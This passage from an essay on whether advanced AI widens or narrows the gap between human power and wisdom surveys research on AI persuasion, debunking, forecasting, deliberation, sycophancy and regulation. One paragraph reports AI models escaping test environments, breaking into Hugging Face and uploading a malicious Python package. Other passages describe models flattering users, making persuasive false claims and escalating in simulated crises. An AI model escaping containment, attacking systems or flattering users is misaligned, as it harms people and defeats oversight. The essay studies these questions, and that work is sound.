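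Developers could reward answers that people find convincing, but that might teach a system to be convincing rather than right. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai describes philosophy as a slow but general way of solving problems for which people have no better method. The largest decisions about AI, such as what goals to give it and how much future people matter, are problems of this kind. Bostrom suggested leaving most philosophy to cleverer successors, but that works only if they are better at philosophy, which Dai's argument gives reason to doubt.

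Mathematics shows how useful a good test is. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI system, Claude, had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproved since 1859. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that a mathematician at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

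At that point nobody understood the whole proof. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reported that a written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge said his own account of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense". Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196*. Mathematicians could trust the result before they understood it because they had a checker, Lean. A government that received 250,000 pages on what goals to give an AI system would have no such checker. Even with the Riemann proof, people had to confirm that the statement at the top of the file was the real hypothesis, because Lean can't check that.

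Scientific research is a useful test of Dai's argument because only some parts of it can be checked quickly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found two teams of AI researchers whose papers were not yet public. They gave each team's question to agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and further credit for experiments. The human researchers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

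The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own computing environments, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted they would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the human researchers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with sensible ideas, much like the human teams' ideas, but dropped them after weak tests on small datasets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing course, and both finished with more than half their credit unspent.

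This fits Dai's argument, but the study also gives a reason to doubt that the difference will last. The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts. If AI can already recognise bad research, developers could use its verdicts to train AI to do better research, and research would have a check after all. However, both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the AI reviewers had recognised poor work or would have rejected anything. The study was also small, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers.

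Work that adds to power isn't always easier to check than work that requires wisdom. Designing a pathogen adds to power but requires slow laboratory tests, while counting warheads helps control power and has a definite right answer. Dai's argument is most convincing for the choice of ends and for one-time decisions.

### Dangerous skills in more hands

Persson and Savulescu worried about a world in which one malicious person could kill millions. People are protected now partly because few of those who would want to do this know how. Suppose a million people could each build a weapon capable of ending civilization, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them would use it that year is about 63 per cent. If only 10,000 of them had the skill, the chance would be about 1 per cent, so an AI system that taught the rest would greatly raise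 the danger without making anyone more malicious.

Government testers, including those at the UK's AI Security Institute, have reported that newer AI systems outperform older ones on tests of hacking and of the knowledge needed for dangerous biological work. This is good evidence that the systems know more, but weaker evidence about what a beginner could do with their help, since making a weapon also takes materials and practical skill. The evidence is more direct for hacking, because AI systems have already done real damage. In *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, Gangwar (2026) writes that AI models escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library for the programming language Python.

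AI capabilities spread quickly from the leading companies to others. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, partly because they learn from American models. A company that withholds a dangerous capability from the public may therefore have less than a year before a rival has it too. AI is also getting cheaper to use. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), which tracks spending by American businesses, found that the average price of a given amount of AI input and output fell by 21 per cent in one month.

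The same skills help defenders. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and Amodei said that companies across the industry were finding similar numbers. This helps only organizations that look for such problems, and many hospitals and town councils can't spare the staff. Software is also easier to protect than the human body, because a company can send a correction to every customer overnight. People can't correct a flaw in the immune system that way, so the spread of biological skill would be harder to offset.

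### Persuasion at machine speed

The Center for Humane Technology argued that technology weakens people's ability to think about the problems it creates, but gave no measurements. There are now measurements for one part of that claim. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with either an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which.

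In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked about it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. The human debaters had many advantages. All had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. They chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing, and the best could win £1,000.

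| Human persuaders | Number | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a contest among 1,154 people | 87 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but this made little or no difference. The AI system normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. The coached debaters did exactly as well as the AI system only when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed. Under those limits, it also made fewer claims that someone could check, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of such claims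 predicted very closely how persuasive a group was.

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser.

Persuading people doesn't necessarily damage their judgement, since a person who hears 37 true facts may end up better informed. It is more troubling that people could hardly tell when the facts were false. They were about as likely to feel that their partner had made things up whether few or many of its claims were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Whether such conversations inform or mislead people therefore depends mostly on whoever builds and instructs the system.

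The effects also faded. When the researchers asked 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect and any effect on donations were no longer detectable. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would make the change last. The participants were paid to talk to a stranger in writing, and might have trusted a friend or a doctor more. The study is strong evidence that AI systems can win a written argument whether or not they are right, but much weaker evidence that they are already making societies less wise.

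### How quickly the rules are coming

Governments are responding to AI faster than they did to most earlier dangers. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still debating the law, and they had to add rules for general-purpose systems, which the first draft had barely considered. The Commission has been able to enforce those rules with fines since August 2026. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. If the danger became widely recognised then, enforcement came a little over three years later. The shortest delay among the earlier hazards was nine years.

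By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, the effective computing power behind a leading AI system would grow more than a thousandfold in three years. Regulators would then often be applying rules written for much weaker systems, though a thousandfold increase in computing power doesn't make a system a thousand times as dangerous.

American rules depend more on companies' consent. Siegler (2026) reports in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that in August 2026 the White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before their general release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed an industry-wide body to test them, with support from other AI leaders. There was no formal agreement to slow down. In September, several leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

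Some of the people building AI now want to slow it down. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. Mathur reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work in the meantime. It will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, according to Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026). Amodei wants legislation that would require companies to assess risks before training, admit outside evaluators and limit the use of AI to improve AI. It would also let regulators block even internal use of a dangerous system. OpenAI has proposed that companies publish a measure of how well their models predict text, so that others can see how fast each company is advancing.

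Anthropic's delay is a small example of putting safety ahead of power, since its staff are using the time to strengthen safeguards. But the delay lasts only six weeks, while legislation takes years, and a company can end a voluntary delay at any time. Gangwar asks whether anyone else will delay too. If nobody does, Anthropic falls behind its competitors and the most advanced systems arrive about as soon as they would have anyway.

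The usual objection to an American slowdown is that China would take the lead. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 or 14 months behind, about twice as far as now, if they couldn't follow American developers so closely. If American companies held each model back for six months, Chinese developers would also have to wait six months to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. The delay would allow time for testing but wouldn't slow development. Limits on computing power would, and ChinaTalk expects them to shrink the American lead, though probably not eliminate it. In the arms race model, restraint therefore gives up less than it seems to, because a rival that relies on copying gains less by continuing alone. The estimate could be wrong, and it would matter less if Chinese developers learned to do without American models.

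### Whether slow adoption leaves time

These concerns would be less urgent if AI changed the world slowly, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue it will in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products, and the slower process of people and organisations learning to use them. Nearly forty years after Edison opened his first power station, electricity had still done little for productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers to benefit from it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, which would give institutions time to adapt. They want governments to make society more resilient to accidents and misuse instead of trying to keep the technology in a few hands.

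Ramp's spending data give them some support. In October 2026 the top 1 per cent of firms spent a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median firm spent about $16. That top 1 per cent, mostly technology and finance companies, provided 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Spending across all firms rose by only 1.65 per cent that month, but prices were falling, so use grew more than spending did. Customer service departments' share of spending also rose from 0.8 to 13.3 per cent between June and October.

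The evidence so far also suggests that AI has not set off a self-sustaining acceleration. Qatar Day reports that Amodei, who has more reason than most to expect one, said current systems can't yet build their successors independently, though he thought they might soon. A study by Kirgis and colleagues, including Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that if AI does only the engineering, the speed of research depends on how much work is left for people. If engineering takes up half of the work, automating it can at most double the pace. A tenfold acceleration would require AI to do at least 90 per cent of the work.

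But cheap engineering might let companies rely less on original thought, because they could try thousands of variations and keep whatever raises a score. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the progress in leading AI systems already comes from work like that. They tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies have since released newer ones.

Slow adoption is a better reply to the worry about speed than to the other worries. A hospital needs approval, training and money before it relies on an AI system, but a criminal who wants to write malicious software with one needs none of these. A campaign can also use AI to send persuasive messages to millions of voters who have never chosen to use it. The firms that build AI also adopt it fastest, while legislatures and regulators are usually slow to adopt new technology. If AI spreads slowly, developers may have its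 help for years before the people meant to supervise them do.

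## Whether advanced AI could make people wiser

People who hope AI will narrow the gap between power and wisdom have made three proposals. Individuals could use AI to improve their own reasoning, groups could use it to reach agreement, or AI systems could do the philosophical and strategic thinking themselves. Legislators and regulators could also use AI to think better, if they adopted it in time. Thousands of people have taken part in experiments on the proposals for individuals and groups, but there is much less evidence about whether AI systems could do the thinking themselves.

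### Changing beliefs with evidence

Many psychologists thought that conspiracy theories meet emotional needs, so believers ignore evidence against them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested this view in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, gave their reasons, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Some then had a short written chat with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to argue against the theory, while others chatted with it about an unrelated topic. The debunking conversations reduced belief by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. According to Scimex's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the AI system's claims as true and none as false.

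In 2026 Phelan warned readers of the journal *Science*, in *Editorial Expression of Concern*, that the study's researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September Costello and colleagues released corrected data covering 748 people in one experiment and 1,346 in the other, and the reduction was still about 20 per cent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own.

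The method also works on beliefs tied to politics and prejudice. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested it on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 American election, and the strongest believers changed their minds most. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports a lasting decline in antisemitic beliefs.

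In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied why the conversations work by changing one feature at a time. Their first experiment had 1,290 participants.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Original version | 10.9 |
| AI informs instead of persuading | 11.6 |
| AI gives much shorter answers | 13.8 |
| Researchers present it as a debate | 11.9 |
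| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI persuades without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts was clearly weaker, although the experiment was too small to detect differences of less than about six points between the others. In a second experiment with 903 people, belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, 11.8 points after a single message answering the participant's own reasons, and 1.4 points after an unrelated conversation. So people seem to have responded mainly to the evidence, and the researchers suggest that a human with equally good evidence might do as well. Still, only 23 per cent of those who leaned towards their theory at the start leaned against it after the full conversation.

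Dropping one false belief does not necessarily make a person a better judge of the next. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) looked for such an improvement after two attacks, the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Within eleven days of each attack, conversations with AI had reduced belief in conspiracy theories about it by about 7 points more than unrelated conversations did, among 472 participants after the first attack and 1,042 after the second. Almost nothing was known about Trump's attacker, so the AI system relied less on evidence and more on urging people to wait for it.

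The results on later events were mixed. Two months after the first experiment, a gunman was found hiding at Trump's property, and participants who had talked to the debunking AI had about half the odds of believing that the truth would be hidden from most people. After a shooting at a Michigan church in 2025, 872 people from the Kirk experiment answered questions about it. The conversations had made no detectable difference to their suspicions, though belief in general conspiracy theories was about 3 points lower among those who had talked to the AI.

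The same method can spread false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), people named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI system then argued for or against it. In the first of four experiments, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The AI was a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, but the ordinary version complied just as readily and was about as effective.

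Instructing the AI to use only accurate arguments cut its ability to promote the theories by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, and left its ability to debunk them almost unchanged. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. So developers can make AI favour the truth, but people do not reliably recognize the truth by themselves.

### How AI forecasters compare with the best people

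Forecasting is a better test of judgement, because researchers can score the answers against what happened. According to *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025), an AI assistant made human forecasters 23 per cent more accurate in an experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues. The researchers also tested an assistant instructed to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events had happened before. It helped too, so some of the benefit may have come from information or extra thought, regardless of the quality of the advice.

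AI systems that forecast by themselves have improved quickly. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters beat AI in quarterly contests through mid-2025, and that their lead was larger at the end than at the start. In February 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus (2026) reported that professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. But in July several systems drew statistically level with the best human forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's own test, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On 5 September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

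The best AI forecasting systems combine models from several companies, which investigate different parts of a question and then debate the answer. Developers can also give a model only the information available on some past date, have it forecast what happened next, and train it on its errors. Human forecasters can't practise this way on events whose outcomes they already know.

Some dispute that AI now forecasts as well as the best people. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, points out in *Not So Fast* that the human scores on ForecastBench come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, examined the questions on which forecasters could see the price in a prediction market, where people bet on events. None of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August, counting AI systems and human groups, had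 reliably done better than copying that price. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches, but its author, who works with an AI forecasting company, has changed his mind since 2025 and now thinks AI is close to the best people.

Existential risk requires forecasts of a harder kind. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists several that nobody has shown AI can make well:

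- what will happen if a government adopts one policy rather than another
- what will happen decades from now
- how fast AI itself will advance

The best forecasters, human and AI, have repeatedly underestimated AI. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, within the year.

### Helping groups agree

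Tristan Harris hoped that language models could find the points on which divided groups agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system to do this, the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Participants in small groups each wrote an opinion on a political question. One model drafted several statements that the group might accept, another predicted how each participant would rank them, and the system chose the winner of a simulated vote. Participants then criticized the statement, and the system revised it.

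The experiments had 5,734 participants in Britain, who preferred the AI system's statements to those of human mediators about 56 per cent of the time. They also rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased, according to the abstract of *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Groups that used the system were less divided afterwards, but groups that only read each other's opinions were not.

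A preference of 56 per cent is modest, and the participants neither talked to each other nor had to live with what they agreed. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the results but argues that AI should support the human relationships that make deliberation democratic. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that few other experiments have tested the idea.

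Agreement can also be unwise. A machine that looked for common ground in the Britain of 1780 would probably have left the slave trade in place, because few people yet opposed it. In an earlier experiment with a different aim, reported in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2023) had 1,574 Americans argue about gun control online while an AI assistant suggested more considerate ways to phrase their messages. The suggestions improved the conversations without changing participants' views on the policy. That would help a society in which a minority is right, because the minority could keep arguing and the majority would be more likely to listen.

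A mediator also cannot supply trust. An AI system could have drafted a compromise between Baruch and Gromyko in 1946, but it could not have provided the inspections needed to make the compromise work.

### Building machines that are wise themselves

If people are slow to become wiser, AI systems might do some of the thinking for them. In *Imagining and building wise machines* (2024), Samuel Johnson and colleagues argue that today's systems perform badly in unfamiliar situations because they lack wisdom. The researchers define wisdom as the ability to deal with problems that have no clear solution because the situation is new, ambiguous or too complex to calculate.

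According to Johnson and colleagues, wise people use two kinds of strategy. The first kind applies directly to the problem, and includes rules of thumb and stories about how similar situations turned out. The second kind regulates a person's own thinking, and includes noticing what they don't know, asking for other points of view, and deciding which rule of thumb fits. Psychologists call this metacognition. A doctor who knows two good rules that recommend opposite treatments, for example, needs metacognition to choose between them or to decide to call a specialist. AI developers have mostly worked on the first kind, and the researchers want them to train and test AI systems for metacognition too.

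This approach partly avoids the question of which values to give a machine, because people who disagree about values can still agree that an adviser should know its limits. But an adviser with good metacognition could serve bad ends. Russell thought that wisdom required some awareness of the ends of life, and knowing the limits of one's knowledge doesn't provide that awareness.

In 2024 the research group AI Impacts held an essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, with $25,000 in prizes. The organizers argued that people will soon face new, high-stakes choices, and that how well they choose may depend on how good automated thinking has become. They therefore saw wise AI as a neglected candidate for differential technological development. The competition attracted about 90 entries, which suggests interest in the idea, but finding out whether it works would take more than essays.

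More practically, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt propose speeding up the development of three kinds of AI tools in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). Forecasting systems and similar tools would improve judgement. Systems for negotiating and verifying agreements would help rivals cooperate. Other tools would address particular dangers, for example by detecting new pathogens. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that people can get such tools sooner by collecting training data, building the software around a model, and paying for computing power, even if they can't affect the pace of AI as a whole.

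Getting a verification tool a few months earlier could matter a great deal. If the effective computing power behind leading systems grows tenfold a year, it roughly triples in six months. A tool that arrives six months early would come into use while the most dangerous systems have about a third of the computing power they would otherwise have had. This helps only if governments adopt the tool as soon as it exists.

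An AI model's ability in mathematics doesn't seem to guarantee ability in ethics. For *MoReBench* (Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, 2025), philosophers wrote more than 23,000 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 moral situations, such as naming a particular consideration or avoiding a harmful recommendation. Neither a model's size nor its scores in mathematics, programming and science predicted how well it did. The models also reasoned better within some moral theories than others. These results are early support for Wei Dai's worry that AI will improve faster at work with checkable answers, though the test predates the strongest current models.

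### Advice that nobody can check

Dai's worry applies most strongly to AI philosophers. If nobody can tell good philosophical advice from bad, developers can't train a system to give the good kind, and users can't tell when to ignore its advice.

People's approval of moral advice is a poor guide to its quality. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) gave 900 Americans moral advice from GPT-4o and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times*. On average, participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The advice may have been better or just more agreeably written, and the ratings can't show which.

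However, people can catch some bad advice without knowing the right answer. Vanessa Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no", so reversing the wording of a dilemma could reverse the advice. If a question has a right answer, two opposite answers can't both be right. An adviser that contradicts itself on 30 per cent of reworded pairs of such questions must therefore be wrong in at least 15 per cent of its answers. Developers can measure how often a model contradicts itself and train it to do so less.

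People can also check whether an AI adviser has its facts right, whether it mentions the strongest objection, and whether it reaches the same conclusion when the user has the opposite interest. These checks would catch a careless adviser but not one that applies a bad principle consistently. People would still have to judge the principles themselves, which is a reason to ask AI for arguments they can examine before asking it for verdicts.

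### Advisers that flatter

Developers often train models on users' ratings, and users like to hear that they are right. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' behaviour about 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own, flattering answers made people surer that they were right and less willing to make up. Participants also rated those answers as better and trusted them more. A flattering model would do the opposite of Russell's patient friend, who told each of two enemies that the other was no worse than most people.

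The experiments on conspiracy theories gave similar results. Costello and colleagues found that participants rated the AI that argued for a theory they half believed as more collaborative and informative than the one that argued against it. They also rated its arguments as stronger, although far more of its claims were false. A company that simply gives users what they rate highly could therefore make them less wise.

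But AI does not have to flatter people. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew, within days, an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering. People will also accept unwelcome news from a machine. Costello and colleagues found that conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories just as much when they were presented as debates. Developers lack a strong commercial reason to build an adviser that disagrees with its users, but forecasting gives them one, because customers who bet on an adviser's answers lose money if the answers are pleasant but wrong.

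### Losing the skill

People who rely on good advice may stop practising the judgement they would need to notice bad advice. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of this at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres adopted it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The patients or the workload may have changed too, so the study does not prove that AI caused the fall.

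*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school. Pupils who could use an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems in mathematics than those without one, but scored 17 per cent worse in an exam when they no longer had it. Other pupils used a version that gave hints, written with teachers' help, instead of answers. They solved even more practice problems and did no worse in the exam than pupils who had no chatbot.

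The tool's design therefore matters a great deal. An adviser that prompts users for their own estimate before giving its own would keep them in practice, though a busy official might resent the delay. Not every lost skill matters, since few people can now navigate by the stars and this has not made people less wise. Losing the ability to question the adviser would be serious, because nobody could then correct its mistakes.

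Another danger is that everyone may rely on the same AI system. If a hundred people all consult it, they share its blind spots, so requiring five of them to agree before anyone acts is little safer than letting each person act alone.

### Who gets better advice first

Traders were among the first to pay for AI forecasts. Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of the forecasting company Preseen, told Hürriyet Daily News (*Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*) that hedge funds are normally the quickest buyers. He expects AI systems to dominate the markets where ordinary people bet, and worries that Russia or China might have better systems. Another company, Mantic, advises a large American firm on likely regulation and has worked for the British government.

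Better forecasts let a trader take money from slower traders, and they may help a company get ahead of its regulator. Both uses increase someone's power but may add little to society's understanding. Tomasik claimed that everyone gains from wisdom, but one of his exceptions was the case in which one side's new abilities defeat the other's aims.

The advantage may not last. According to Astral Codex Ten, general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialized forecasting systems, so a citizens' group could soon have nearly the same forecasts as a hedge fund. Debunking conversations need only an ordinary model and the right instructions. But people also need the means to act on what they learn. A villager with a perfect flood forecast still needs a road out, and a regulator who foresees that a product will be dangerous still needs the legal power to stop it.

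### A government in a crisis

Suppose satellites show a rival country moving missiles towards the border, and a cabinet has 24 hours to decide whether to mobilize its army. Its officials would normally spend 20 of those hours gathering and comparing reports. An AI adviser does this in one hour and estimates a 30 per cent chance of an attack within a week.

Whether the decision is wiser depends first on what the cabinet does with the other 23 hours. If ministers use them to telephone the rival, question the satellite data and think of other options, they have gained the time to deliberate that Robert Kennedy said the Americans needed in 1962. If they mobilize at once, they have only acted faster. If the rival has a similar adviser and fears a quick move, both sides may feel they have less time than before.

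The estimate of 30 per cent also doesn't measure what the cabinet needs to know, which is how mobilizing would change the chance of war. Records of past crises can mislead an adviser about that effect.

| Type of crisis | Government mobilized | War followed | Government waited | War followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 30 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Mild | 10 | 1 | 50 | 5 |
| All | 40 | 16 (40%) | 60 | 10 (17%) |

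War followed half of the severe crises and a tenth of the mild ones whether or not the government mobilized, so mobilizing made no difference. The totals make it seem to more than double the risk of war because governments mobilized more often in severe crises. The opposite error is just as possible, and an adviser that has not learned to separate a decision's effect from the circumstances in which it was made could confidently push a cabinet either way. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing whether AI can make this distinction in a strategy game, where researchers can replay the same moment with one decision changed.

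Ministers should also check whether the AI adviser is telling them what they want to hear. They can give it the same evidence with the countries' names exchanged, or have a hawk and a dove ask it the same question separately. If the advice changes, something other than the evidence is affecting it. Each minister could write down an estimate before seeing the adviser's, which would preserve some independent judgement and show where they disagree. One reason for this care is a 2024 study in which Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of rival countries. All five tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict. Those models are now old, and a simulation differs from a real crisis, so the result is a reason to test newer systems rather than a forecast of how they would behave.

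In the arms race model, even flawless advice could leave both countries worse off. An adviser that perfectly served a ruler who cared only about his own country would tell him to build the weapon. To reach a wiser decision, somebody has to ask the adviser what would be best for both peoples and how each country could check the other's promises. The adviser could raise these questions unprompted if its developers had trained it to, but a government buying an adviser for its own defence might well prefer one that doesn't.

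## Objections that the argument is elitist or self-serving

Some critics object less to the idea of a wisdom gap than to the people who argue for it. They say that the argument makes everyone responsible for dangers that a few people create, puts experts in charge, or profits the people who repeat it. Objections to the people making the argument don't refute its premises, since someone with a bad motive can still make a good argument. But objections to the argument's claims about "humanity", or about who decides what is wise, could change its conclusion even if power has outrun wisdom.

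### Who "humanity" is

Ord writes that if we steer humanity to safety, we will have time to think. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) ask who "we" are. Most researchers on existential risk work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires and millionaires fund a disproportionate share of the research. Cremer and Kemp have both worked in the field they criticize.

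Cremer and Kemp argue that three unusual beliefs shaped the field. Transhumanists think it would be valuable for people to become something more than human. Total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible, which can mean creating as many happy people as possible. Strong longtermists think that in some situations people ought to choose whatever is best for the very long run. Cremer and Kemp call this combination the techno-utopian approach. They doubt that many people share it, and note that in one survey fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted even consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

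The combination shaped the definition of existential risk. Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. If people lived fairly and sustainably for another billion years without much new technology, that would count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Ord avoids this by leaving humanity's "potential" undefined until the long reflection. But Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell what threatens humanity's potential, or when it is safe, without some idea of what that potential is.

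This is a good objection to parts of Ord's project, but it weakens the wisdom gap argument less. Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would agree extinction is worth avoiding, and they suggest studying extinction and global catastrophe separately from the question of which futures are best. The wisdom gap argument still works when the two are separated. Someone who has never heard of transhumanism and cares only about people now alive has enough reason to worry about a weapon that could kill them all.

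Luke Kemp makes a more political criticism in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), where "Goliaths" are societies in which a few people dominate the rest. According to ZME Science's *Self-termination is most likely*, he analysed more than 400 societal collapses over 5,000 years and concluded that modern civilization will probably destroy itself. In one of his talks, summarized in the Fairness Foundation's *Cursed by inequality*, he argues that rising inequality weakened societies before every major collapse, while elites blocked reforms that would have taken away their privileges.

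In an interview in Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, Kemp attributes the present danger to a few rich, secretive groups rather than to human nature. He says only these groups produce nuclear weapons, climate change and AI. He names the military-industrial complex, big technology companies and the fossil fuel industry, and says they compete for profit and power and cover up the risks.

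Malm and Hornborg (2014), in *The geology of mankind?*, had already made a similar complaint about the Anthropocene, the proposed epoch in which humanity dominates the Earth's natural systems. They object to the usual story of a species that learned to control fire and went on to change the climate, because humankind in general neither created the fossil-fuel economy nor keeps it going. By their figures, the richest 7 per cent of people produced half of all carbon dioxide emissions early this century, and the poorest 45 per cent produced 7 per cent. They also think the species story discourages action, presumably because nobody can change a whole species. *Delusions about the Human in the Anthropocene* adds that saying "we are all in it together" lets policymakers treat everyone as equally responsible.

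The same complaint applies to Ord's history, in which humans progress through cooperation, farming and invention to the atomic bomb. Almost nobody knew the bomb existed before it was used in 1945, and the public had no vote on it.

If a few people hold the power, though, there is still a gap between what they can do and either their own judgement or everyone else's ability to stop them. Suppose ten executives could each make a billion dollars from a product with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. Each would run about the same risk of dying that American loggers accept every year for ordinary wages, but the expected number of deaths among all eight billion people would be eight million. The executives could be well informed and quite careful with their own lives and still go ahead. More foresight would not stop them, because they take the profit while everyone shares the risk.

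This corrects the view that the solution is for people in general to become more mature. It is also mildly encouraging, since CFCs were easier to control than carbon dioxide partly because so few companies made them.

Kemp's explanation fits nuclear weapons, which nine governments control, but it fits engineered pathogens badly, because the fear is that thousands of people without money or influence will learn to make them. Sharing power equally would make that problem worse. Ordinary people also don't always choose the safer course, as the survey of Americans about a nuclear strike on Iran showed.

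### Who says that society is lagging

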